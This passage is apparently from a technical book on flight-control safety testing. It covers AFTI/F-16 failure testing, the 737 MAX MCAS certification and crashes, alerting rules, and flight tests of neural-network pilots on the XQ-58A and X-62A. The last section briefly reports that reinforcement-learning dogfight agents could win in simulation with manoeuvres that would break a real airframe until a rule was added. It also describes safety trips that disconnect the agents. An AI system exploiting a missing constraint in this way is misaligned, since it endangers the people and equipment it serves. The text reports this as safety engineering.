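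The gun test needed an elaborate set-up, because a parked aircraft has no airspeed and its control system doesn't use its settings for fast flight. Failures on a real aircraft can also damage it. During one engine start, the AFTI/F-16's computers failed because they were in a ground diagnostic mode that couldn't handle the change of power supply. A canard, one of the extra control surfaces near the nose, then swung to its limit and damaged the nose-gear door.

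### Failure modes and effects testing

In *failure modes and effects testing* (FMET), engineers work through failures systematically, normally on a simulator with real flight computers. They start by listing the components, much as they would for an FMEA. For airspeed, the list might include the pressure sensor, the converter that turns its signal into numbers, the computer, its power supply and the data links to the other computers. They also list the parts of the fault-detection software, because it controls what happens after a failure. A learned airspeed estimator could go on the list, although engineers would need other methods to find the inputs that cause wrong estimates.

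Next, they choose the ways in which each component will fail. With an airspeed signal, they might use these:

| Failure type | What testers do to the signal | Why the software may handle it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Disconnect it or cut its power | Zero may look like a valid reading |
| Stuck | Hold it at its last value | It agrees with the other sensors until the speed changes |
| Drifting | Add an error that grows slowly | It can mislead the controls before the error reaches the alarm limit |
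| Noisy | Add rapid random variation | It may cross the limit only briefly |
| Intermittent | Connect and disconnect it | It may recover before the software confirms a failure |

Mackall advised testers to go beyond "hardover" failures, in which a signal or control surface jumps to its limit. A hardover can be very dangerous, but software may detect it more easily than a slow drift.

The engineers then build a matrix of single and double failures. Suppose there are ten components, each with five failure types, for a total of 50 single failures. Each could be followed by any of the 45 failures in the other nine components, so there are 50 × 45 = 2,250 double failures. The order matters because the software has already stopped using the first failed part when the second one fails. Running every pair at five combinations of speed and altitude would take 11,250 tests.

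Before each test, engineers should write down which part the software should stop using, how quickly it should do so, how far the aircraft may lurch and what the crew should see. Otherwise, they may argue afterwards about whether the system passed. Mackall recommended setting limits on the aircraft's motion and structural loads instead of using criteria such as "reasonable transients".

Testers then inject the failure and compare the result with the prediction. On the AFTI/F-16, they wrote a report whenever the two differed and classified the cause as hardware, software or both. They closed the report only after engineers had fixed the problem satisfactorily, documented the fix and retested it. Retesting a fix is fairly straightforward, but it's harder to decide how much else to retest in case the fix has broken something. The AFTI/F-16 team tested each change directly and then ran a standard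 set of acceptance tests.

Pilots also use the tests to practise finding faults and following emergency procedures. In the AFTI/F-16's cockpit, a warning light came on when something failed, and a display showed what it was. The pilot could try to reset the system and, if that didn't work, had to land with reduced control or switch to a backup. In one group of tests, engineers checked that pilots could clear a brief sensor fault but not a permanent one. Pilots had to look up numerical codes to identify the failed part and its computer channel. Some of this detail was meant only for engineers, and pilots became confused when they tried to decode it. Simulator tests are a good way to find such problems before the warnings and checklists are final.

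### The AFTI/F-16's failed demonstration

Earlier digital control systems needed at least four channels to keep working fully after any two failures. The AFTI/F-16's designers wanted to achieve this with three, to save money on equipment and maintenance. This is difficult because after one channel fails, the other two may disagree, and the system has to determine which is right. The specification required a 95% chance that the aircraft would still be fully operational after a second failure of similar equipment. The aircraft also had an analogue backup that didn't depend on the digital software.

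The specification called for checking the reliability figures by analysis alone. Mackall thought fault trees were sufficient for simple hardware without spare channels, but not for a system in which software managed several channels. The programme therefore ran an extensive set of failure tests.

A full matrix of double failures would have had nearly 1,000 combinations. Engineers at General Dynamics, the contractor, selected a smaller set and later added three tests. They had to consider the purpose of each test. Mackall warned that every cut weakened the case for safety, because the main purpose was to show that the aircraft responded correctly to each failure. The contractor first ran the selected tests alone, and government pilots and engineers then joined for a formal demonstration.

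The first demonstration failed because the control system responded wrongly to failures. The testers also had trouble deciding what the right response would have been. The specification had 40 requirements for how the aircraft should handle, but only one for how it should tolerate faults. That one required the aircraft to keep operating after two failures and to lose control no more than once in ten million one-hour flights. It didn't specify what should happen if, for example, one computer lost power during a landing approach.

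The tests went on for five months and uncovered more than 40 discrepancies. Three of the most serious were:

- When one computer lost power, all three digital channels shut down and the aircraft switched to its analogue backup.
- When one converter between analogue and digital signals failed, the same thing happened.
- When two sources of pitch-rate data failed during an approach, the nose dropped and the pilot couldn't stop it.

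In a simple fault tree, the three channels would sit under an AND gate, but the first two discrepancies show that a single failure could shut down all three. Engineers had developed the channels, the control software and the fault detection separately, and these tests were the first time they all had to work together.

Mackall concluded that FMEA could not replace FMET, because engineers could find some of these interactions only with the real hardware and software. He was writing about one research aircraft with an unusually complicated control system, but any analyst who traces a failure on paper has to assume how the software will react, and these tests showed that such assumptions can be badly wrong.

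### Why three healthy computers disagreed

The AFTI/F-16's three computers were not synchronized because its designers worried that lightning or electrical interference could disable all three at once if they shared a timing signal. The computers therefore read the sensors at slightly different moments and could get slightly different values.

The designers knew about this effect. In their worst case, the pilot moved the stick from zero to full command in a tenth of a second. The basic control programs ran 64 times a second, so two computers might read the stick up to 1/64 of a second apart and differ by about 16% of full command. The designers had the computers read the sensors four times as often, which brought the difference below 4%.

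Even small differences between channels make faults harder to detect. The system compared the three channels and treated a large disagreement as a failure. With a low limit on disagreement, the system could catch a real fault early but might also reject a healthy channel. With a high limit, a faulty channel could affect the controls for longer.

On flight 44, the pilot applied full rudder pedal at about 170 knots. In the control mode he was using, the software removed pedal commands below that speed to keep the aircraft controllable. Sensor noise and the timing differences gave the three computers airspeeds that differed by 3 knots, so each let through a different amount of the pedal command. Each then used its own value to start an *integrator*, a calculation that keeps a running total of its input, and the three commands to the canards drifted apart.

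Three-channel voting works when two healthy channels agree and outvote the faulty one. Here, each channel disagreed with the other two and registered them as failed, although all the hardware was healthy.

The analogue backup failed to take over. The designers had considered two simultaneous failures impossible, so the software had no way to deal with them. The pilot couldn't reset the system, but he landed safely with one digital channel controlling the aircraft.

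Testers had run the relevant control modes on the simulator for months and tested the removal of pedal commands many times, but the three airspeeds had never differed enough to cause the problem. The testers did not control the sensor noise or the timing differences between the computers, and they did not know the exact values in each channel. A matrix of component failures would not have included this case, since no component had failed.

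The system had given some warning on flights 23 and 28, when it reported a single failed channel three times. Engineers were concerned that random timing differences might cause more than one channel to fail, but the programme accepted the risk.

### What the ground tests missed

Over a year of flight testing, the AFTI/F-16 had one real in-flight failure in its control system, caused by a loose pin in the wiring. It also had 15 false failure reports, all from design mistakes. Mackall explained that separate tests of the hardware and software would not have found these mistakes, because the hardware was sound and the software did what its specification required. Engineers could find them only by testing the complete system in conditions very close to flight.

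An inaccurate simulator could make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe. On flight 36, the pilot applied full rudder to make the aircraft fly slightly sideways. The test rules allowed a sideslip angle of up to 10 degrees, and practice on the simulator suggested that the aircraft would stay within that limit. In the air, the aircraft reached 14 degrees and then went out of control for about three seconds. It rolled right over, and the loads on its tail exceeded the design limit.

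The simulator's aerodynamic data stopped at 10 degrees. Engineers had also approximated the wind-tunnel results with a straight line, which made the simulated aircraft more stable than the real one. During the loss of control, all the control surfaces moved at full speed together, the hydraulic pressure dropped, and the system reported failures in both canard actuators. The ground simulator had used electronic models of the actuators, so it could not reproduce the pressure drop. Mackall recommended connecting the simulation to the complete aircraft so that testers could use the real actuators.

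The fuselage also blocked airflow to a probe on the side of the aircraft, causing a false air-data reading. Engineers found that at some other speeds and angles, this single false reading would have shut down the whole digital system. They accepted the risk until they could change the software.

In another incident, the testers had used the right equipment, but their ground tests had run the engine too slowly to reveal the problem. A pilot practising for an engine failure switched on the emergency power unit while the engine was running fast. The voltage rose to 36 volts, and protective relays set at 35 volts disconnected the normal power supply, although every part was working within its specification. The flight controls ran on batteries until the aircraft landed.

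On flight 15, the unit that passed on the pilot's choice of control mode began to send 50 requests a second. The flight control system changed mode five times a second, which felt to the pilot like rough air. Staff in the control room spotted the cause, and the pilot switched off the unit. Engineers later recreated the fault on the simulator and found that the digital system would have shut down if the pilot had been manoeuvring. During the design, they had worried that this unit had no backup.

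The engineers made 129 software changes in 13 releases during the year of flight tests. They found three coding errors in releases they had already approved for flight, each from a recent change. One was in a fix for a false failure report, which had occurred because the three computers could choose different paths through the control program. The engineers added a vote to keep the computers on the same path, and the fix passed extensive simulator tests. But the false report came back when the pilot repeated the manoeuvre that had triggered it, because the computers were taking the vote but still using their own choices. The simulator had not included sensor noise, so the computers had probably agreed too often for the tests to expose the mistake.

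More testing of the same kind could not have covered every case. If engineers had divided the timing difference between computers into one-millisecond steps, three computers running 64 cycles a second would have had about 16 × 16 = 256 timing patterns. Running 1,000 double failures with each pattern would take 256,000 tests. At ten minutes each, the tests would take almost five years of continuous work for a single speed and altitude. Mackall estimated that conventional testing of such a complex system would take a decade, and called the unsynchronised design untestable.

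He wanted designers to remove the random timing differences and make sure every channel used the same sensor values. Where they couldn't remove such a difference, he wanted them to limit it and run enough extra tests to predict its effects statistically. He also wanted testers to add realistic noise to simulated sensors and push the inputs to their physical limits, including how fast they could change.

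## Turning known failures into warnings, checklists and training

Engineers who inject a failure on the ground know what they have broken, but a pilot who meets the same failure in flight has only the instruments and the aeroplane's behaviour to go by. Manufacturers, regulators, airlines and mechanics therefore record each known failure in a series of documents for different readers. If the documents agree, a pilot who has never seen the failure can recognise it, deal with it and report it to someone who can repair it. Several of these documents for the Boeing 737 MAX left out the same failure, and 346 people died in two crashes.

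### One failure, seven documents

The stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at an airliner's tail. An electric motor tilts it to *trim* the aeroplane, which means balancing it so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. In a *runaway stabiliser*, the motor runs when it shouldn't and forces the nose up or down. On a Boeing 737, the documents cover this failure as follows:

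| Document | Who writes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | The manufacturer, for the FAA to review | How severe a runaway is, assuming a certain response from the pilots |
| Alert specification | The manufacturer | The signs: no dedicated light, but a trim wheel turning by the pilots' knees and a heavier column |
| Checklist | The manufacturer, sometimes adapted by the airline | Hold the column, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, switch off the trim motor, trim by hand |
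| Flight manual | The manufacturer, for the FAA to approve | The approved procedure and the aeroplane's limits |
| Minimum equipment list | The airline, within a master list from the FAA | Whether the aeroplane may leave with part of its trim system out of use, and for how long |
| Simulator syllabus | The airline, from the FAA's minimum training | When pilots practise the failure, and in what form |
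| Maintenance records | Pilots and mechanics | What the crew saw, what the computers stored and which test confirmed the repair |

The first document affects all the others. If engineers overestimate how quickly pilots will spot a runaway, they may class it as less severe than it is. The manufacturer can then install a simpler system, and pilots may get less training for its failure.

Pilots do the first steps of the runaway checklist from memory. Manufacturers generally reserve memory steps for failures that would become much worse while a pilot found and read the right page. They keep these steps few because people forget things under stress. The failure also needs a distinctive sign, since a memorised response to the wrong failure can do harm.

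An FAA panel called a flight standardization board recommends the minimum training for each type of aeroplane. When a new model resembles an old one, the board may have pilots fly it to see how much extra training they need. These trials usually involve only two or three crews besides the FAA's own pilots. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, interviewed ten FAA staff about this work and found that the board's criteria were loose. One test depends on the "degree of difficulty" of flying the new model compared with the old, but the FAA's guidance doesn't define the phrase. If a crew failed, the board used expert judgement to decide whether to allow another attempt, and it did not document its reasons.

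### Warnings, cautions and advisories

The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) has been the US rule on alerts in airliners since 2011. It sorts alerts into three categories by how soon the crew must notice a problem and how soon they must act. The FAA wrote it partly to align US and European standards, and EASA's counterpart, CS 25.1322, uses the same categories.

| Category | Crew must notice | Crew must act | Colour | Typical example |
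|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | The aeroplane is about to hit the ground |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | One hydraulic system has failed |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green | One of several fuel pumps has stopped |

A warning or caution must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as a light and a sound. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the circular that accompanies this rule, also recommends giving the most urgent dangers their own alerts, because a general alarm would make the pilots look for its cause. A ground-proximity system, for example, has its own spoken command and its own message in front of each pilot. Audible alerts, including spoken ones, should sound one at a time, but a more urgent alert may interrupt another.

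Designers can also *inhibit* an alert, meaning prevent it from appearing. The FAA recommends this when the alert could distract the crew or prompt a dangerous response. For example, many airliners inhibit minor alerts during the fast part of the take-off run, because a pilot who brakes hard for a trivial fault could run off the end of the runway. The FAA also recommends inhibiting an alert that is of no use to the crew, or combining several alerts with one cause into a single message. The manufacturer must show that any delay or omission is safe.

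The FAA wants crews to be able to silence a normal alert easily, but when the alerting system itself has failed, silencing an alert should be hard to do by habit. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to silence a false alert. It warns that pilots who get too many false alerts may ignore a real one.

An alert should lead the crew to the right checklist. If several checklists apply, the crew should be able to tell easily which comes first. The FAA wants manufacturers to check both points in tests, and to evaluate alerts individually and in combination.

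### Timing pilots in a simulator

Besides timing pilots' responses to a simulated failure, engineers can ask pilots to rate their workload, or give them a second task and see whether they neglect it.

Cardosi and colleagues reviewed published reaction times and found few, partly because manufacturers keep theirs private. In simulator studies from the early 1980s, pilots took two to three seconds to detect a message that needed immediate action, five to six seconds to decide what to do, and one to two seconds to begin doing it. The researchers concluded that designers should allow eight to 11 seconds.

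Pilots' reaction times vary widely with the situation. In an early study of collision-avoidance equipment, pilots took between one and seven seconds to respond to a command to climb or descend. In a later study they took less than two seconds on average, but they had been given 40 seconds' notice of the other aircraft and had practised several times. Surprise slows pilots down. In a French study, an automatic system unexpectedly levelled the aeroplane during a descent, and only seven of the 16 pilots worked out what had happened and responded correctly, taking 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added a cue that explained the conflict, the pilots responded faster and all of them responded correctly.

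Cardosi and colleagues caution that simulator results are a best case, and that test pilots are poor predictors of how airline pilots will behave. Congress has required the FAA to use airline pilots of varying experience in its evaluations, including some from foreign airlines. The FAA staff interviewed welcomed US airline pilots, but several objected to foreign ones because the FAA doesn't control their training and might not know how to interpret a failure. That is a real difficulty, but foreign pilots will fly the aeroplane too, and the manufacturer needs to know before delivery if they struggle with it.

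As with failures, there are too many combinations of alerts to test them all. But testers don't need to try every combination if they inject the cause of a failure instead of imitating one of its effects. For example, when they falsify a sensor reading, the aeroplane's own software produces all the alerts that pilots would get in flight.

### How Boeing assessed MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737. At high angles of attack, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked.

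MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It started when the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor passed a limit that varied with speed. The pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on their control columns. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS pushed the nose down again, so a sensor stuck at a high value could make it do this repeatedly.

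Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. In 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds, reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the same class. If Boeing had classed such an activation as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed a design in which a single faulty sensor could cause it.

The class depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would notice the trim wheel turning, the column getting heavier or the flight path changing, and would then correct the aeroplane with the column or the trim switches. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow that checklist. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

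In the simulator, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not falsify the sensor reading, so the pilots faced one problem with clear signs. In flight, a false reading would also set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and make the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing tested none of these effects together with MCAS. The stabiliser's movement could also mislead pilots, because an ordinary runaway stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and then started again.

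Boeing had some evidence that a slow response to an unwanted MCAS activation could be disastrous. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee.

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA set up a panel with NASA and foreign regulators, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in its certification documents, as Reuters reported. It also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work properly, and that Boeing employees who certified the aeroplane on the FAA's behalf had faced "undue pressures", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

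### What pilots and mechanics were not told

Before the first crash, Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out, and the FAA board that set the training agreed. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could qualify on the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator session. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the board about how MCAS worked. One of them stood trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

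The MAX should also have alerted pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. By mistake, the display software activated the alert only on aeroplanes with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which most airlines hadn't bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later software update. Boeing did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

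The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and it gave pilots no steps to perform from memory, but it might have helped mechanics. In October 2018, Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, fitted one of its MAX aircraft with a second-hand sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. On the next flight, the sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker ran from take-off to landing, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off again and left it off. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

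After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that adjusts how heavy the controls feel. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew had not logged the stick shaker activation or their use of the runaway stabiliser procedure. Mechanics flushed the air-data equipment and cleaned an electrical connector, which were reasonable responses to the faults they knew about, but they left the bad sensor in place for the next crew.

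### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with the same false reading. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aeroplane's altitude and speed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so. The crew countered it with the trim switches each time, but the last few corrections were too small. The aeroplane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

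Nine days later, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to switch off the trim motor and leave it off. It did not name MCAS, though Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. MCAS then moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to correct it about 12 seconds after the movement started, which was close to the range in the earlier simulator studies but about three seconds after the movement had ended. After a second MCAS input, the crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, as the new procedure required.

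The aeroplane was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. They could not turn the hand wheel far enough, probably because the high airspeed put too much force on the stabiliser. About half a minute before impact, the trim motor was evidently on again. The pilots made two brief corrections, MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aeroplane dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died.

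The NTSB compared both flights with the earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely. The three crews each responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described "a gap" between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what happened, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

### The argument about the crews

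Some people thought that poor flying was a main cause. The journalist and pilot William Langewiesche argued in 2019 that better airmen would have controlled the aeroplane. Sam Graves, a US representative and pilot, said in Congress that US-trained crews would have coped. Both investigations partly supported this view. The Indonesian investigators found that the pilots showed some of the same weaknesses on the accident flight as in their training records. In Ethiopia, the crew left the engines at take-off power while the aeroplane accelerated past its speed limit. When the Ethiopian investigators published their final report in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had been a cause but objected that the report did not deal adequately with the crew's performance. France's investigators made a similar criticism.

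Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, disagreed with those who blamed the pilots. He told Congress that he had tried the scenario in a simulator and, even knowing what was coming, could see how crews would run out of time.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots responding correctly and promptly, but Boeing hadn't shown that ordinary crews would do so with all the alerts present. The assessment was therefore flawed, even though a more skilful crew might have saved either aeroplane. A separate FAA design rule requires manufacturers to minimise crew errors and help pilots detect and manage the ones they make. A system that becomes deadly when pilots make foreseeable mistakes is badly designed, even if their airline should have trained them better.

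### Changes since 2019

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots and for cockpit systems that direct the crew to the most urgent action, with rules requiring both.

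The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ too much. It activates only once each time that angle rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing activated the disagreement alert on all aircraft and revised the checklists, and the FAA required simulator training. EASA also allowed pilots to pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stick-shaker warning. The FAA's circular rejects this as the primary way to silence a false alert, but the MAX had no better method.

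The rules for new designs have also changed, beyond what Congress demanded in 2020 on pilots' response times. The FAA's new regulation, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardised the criteria for assessing systems, including flight controls. The industry body GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations on crew assumptions, response times and the choice of pilots, and followed up with *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025).

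Progress on alerts has been slower. The FAA had excused the MAX from parts of its 2011 alerting rule because the aeroplane was a revision of an older design. In 2020 Congress set a deadline after which newly certified airliners would need a system that helped crews prioritise alerts. Two versions of the MAX missed it, and Congress exempted them in 2022 in return for other safety improvements. *FAA REDAC Subcommittee on Human Factors* (Holder, 2024) presents the view of the FAA's outside advisers that the agency's alerting guidance was "woefully out of date". A research project on new standards had not yet been funded. In August 2026 the FAA still listed the 2010 circular as active.

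### Qantas flight 32

Good alerting systems can also overwhelm a crew. On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines. Unlike the 737 MAX's system, the A380's central alerting system ranks messages and displays the checklist for each. It produced dozens of messages, and the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the first set of procedures.

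The pilots did not follow every instruction. One was to move fuel to balance the wings, but they held off because they didn't know whether the pipes were intact. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he stopped trying to keep track of what had failed and asked what still worked. The crew tested the aeroplane's handling before the approach and calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed safely with all 469 people on board.

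The flight shows that a ranked list of alerts can be valuable even when some of its instructions are wrong for the damage. It isn't evidence that better pilots would have prevented the MAX crashes, because this crew had advantages that the Lion Air and Ethiopian pilots lacked. There were five pilots in the cockpit, the aeroplane stayed under control, and they had time to think.

The A380's designers had written a checklist for each failed system, but they could not write one for every pattern of damage from a burst engine. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a simple and familiar failure, blocked pitot tubes. French investigators found that the series of messages did not help the crew identify the blockage or connect it with the right procedure. With Boeing's MCAS, the runaway stabilizer checklist contained a remedy, but the signs didn't lead pilots to it quickly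 enough.

Warnings, checklists and training work best when engineers can list the failures in advance, give each a sign pilots will recognise, and find a remedy that works in the time available. They can often do all of this for a valve or a motor. A learned component may give a wrong answer without any part breaking or any obvious sign, so its designers may have nothing to put in a checklist.

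## Developmental flight test

Before a new aeroplane or new flight software first flies, engineers predict how it will behave, and pilots practise for its known failures. In developmental flight test, they check those predictions on the real aircraft. Some will be wrong, so test teams have developed ways to find the errors while the crew can still recover. The US Air Force has used the same methods to fly fighters controlled by neural networks. The methods protected the crews well, but testers learned less about the software than they would have about an ordinary aircraft.

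### Planning for the dangers of the test

While an FMEA covers failures of the aircraft, a *test hazard analysis* covers dangers that the test adds, such as flying faster than anyone has flown this design before. For each hazard, the team writes down the possible causes, the effect, the steps that make the hazard less likely and what the crew will do if it happens. The team then rates the remaining risk, usually as low, medium or high.

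A board of experienced testers from outside the project reviews the test plan, because people who have worked on a test for months have a schedule to keep and may stop noticing its dangers. The board can ask for more ground tests, smaller steps or tighter limits. Riskier tests need approval from someone more senior.

During the flight, the aircraft transmits measurements by radio to a control room. Engineers there watch loads and vibrations that the pilot can't see, and can tell the pilot to stop the test. A second aircraft, the *chase*, often flies nearby. Its pilot looks for leaks and loose panels, watches for other traffic and can lead the test aircraft home if its instruments fail.

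An aircraft with experimental flight controls also has a proven backup control system. The team has to test the switch to the backup as carefully as the experimental controls, because the backup can fail to take over, as happened on the AFTI/F-16.

### A build-up from slow to fast

In a *build-up*, the team starts with the least demanding test point and moves towards the most demanding in small steps, comparing each result with the prediction before going on. Suppose engineers hang a new sensor pod under a fighter's wing and want to approve it for flight at up to 450 knots. The main hazard is *flutter*, in which the airflow strengthens a vibration until the wing breaks. The engineers track the damping, which measures how quickly a vibration dies away and is zero when it doesn't die away at all.

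At each speed, the pilot taps the stick to shake the wing, and the control room works out the damping. The team agrees on its stop limits before take-off. The pilot will slow down if the damping falls below 3% or more than half a percentage point below the prediction, or if the control room loses the radio data.

| Speed | Predicted damping | Measured damping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 5.0% | 5.1% | Continue |
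| 350 knots | 4.6% | 4.5% | Continue |
| 400 knots | 4.1% | 3.6% | Continue, but halve the next step, because damping fell almost twice as much as predicted |
| 425 knots | 3.8% | 3.1% | Slow down and land, because the result is 0.7 points below the prediction |
| 450 knots | 3.5% | Not flown | Correct the model first |

The wing was still safe at 425 knots, but the team stopped because the model was wrong and the next step relied on it. A straight line through the last two measurements gives damping of 2.6% at 450 knots, which is below the limit, and zero at 580 knots. Damping falls more steeply as speed rises, so flutter could begin below 580 knots. The engineers would correct the model and return to the board with a new plan, or accept a lower speed limit for the pod.

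### Retesting after a software change

When engineers change software that has already passed its tests, they use *regression testing* to check that they haven't broken something else. Rerunning every test is seldom practical, so they choose which tests to rerun by tracing what the change could affect.

Suppose engineers alter a filter that smooths the airspeed signal. They test the filter itself, then every function that uses airspeed, such as the stall warning and the autopilot. They also look for functions that only share a computer with the filter, because an unrelated task may finish late if the new filter takes longer to run. They need less suspicion of a problem to retest functions that could do more harm. They also run a fixed set of core tests on every release, in case they have missed a connection. In flight, the crew usually returns to a less demanding test point and confirms the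 old result before resuming the build-up.

Engineers can't trace a change through a neural network's weights, so they have no good reason to skip any of the network's tests after retraining it. They can still limit retesting of the rest of the aircraft if the network is isolated from other software and something else restricts what it can make the aircraft do.

### Hazard analysis for a neural network pilot

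In July 2023, an Air Force team at Eglin in Florida flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone, under neural network control. Colonel Tucker Hamilton said the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework" (ASDNews, *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie*, 2023). *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how the testers looked for weaknesses in that framework before the flight.

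The network controlled the drone's roll rate, throttle and vertical acceleration. The drone's computer kept each command within a permitted range and disabled the network if the drone exceeded its speed or altitude limits. Developers had also trained the network to stay within those limits and programmed it to disable itself if it broke them. A remote pilot could switch the network off at any time.

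The testers couldn't list the network's failure modes, so they assumed that it might command anything at any moment. They used *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), in which analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. They then consider how each command could cause harm if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or too long. The analysis exposed three gaps:

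- The computer limited each command separately and kept no record of earlier ones, so it would allow dangerous combinations and growing oscillations.
- The testers couldn't easily change the speed and altitude limits, so they could not try out the automatic cut-off without flying up to the real ones.
- The remote pilot's display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but this didn't always mean that the network was in control.

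By then the design was fixed, and the team had to cover the gaps with extra test procedures. Bowers and Thomas found this heavy-handed and recommended doing the analysis during design. In a research study, Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues (*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, 2022) had similarly used STPA to choose safety limits for a learned autopilot in formation flight. Engineers can use STPA to identify how a network's errors could affect the aircraft, but not to estimate how often those errors will occur.

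### Dogfights in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme to see whether neural networks could fly a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft.

The networks, known as *agents*, had been trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewarded them for doing well in repeated fights against simulated opponents. They consistently beat human pilots in the simulator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. But those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could have won with a manoeuvre that would break a real fighter. The developers added such a rule before the live dogfights.

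Three companies supplied agents, and Johns Hopkins University supplied another for comparison. Shield AI, one of the companies, describes its preparations in *Autonomy for the World*. It tested its agents in a detailed simulation and then with real aircraft hardware on the ground. The agents were expected to win more than 90% of fights when attacking and lose fewer than 10% when defending. The rules for breaking off a live fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

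A system of *safety trips* protected the aircraft whichever agent was flying. The Air Current reports that engineers had proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for the AI flights. It monitors more than 200 limits, and when the aircraft approaches one, it disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. His assessment rested on the safety trips, since he also described the agents as "completely unproven robots".

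Agents first flew the aircraft over several days in December 2022. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reported some differences from the simulated results. The team could correct such differences quickly because the safety trips didn't depend on the agent. *Aerospace America* reported that engineers often changed the software overnight and loaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), they could also swap one agent for another in minutes, and pilots sometimes flew tests for two research programmes within hours of each other.

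The tests built up to close combat in stages, as is usual. The agents first defended against a crewed F-16, then attacked it, and finally flew at it nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the U.S. Air Force. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

Pilots on the early flights noticed that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the company says the next flights were safer and more precise.

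The official total is 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to Defense Department dates reported by DefenseScoop (2024), the flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the first dogfights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 came before the dogfights. The official version is probably right, but neither account makes clear how many flights involved a live opponent.

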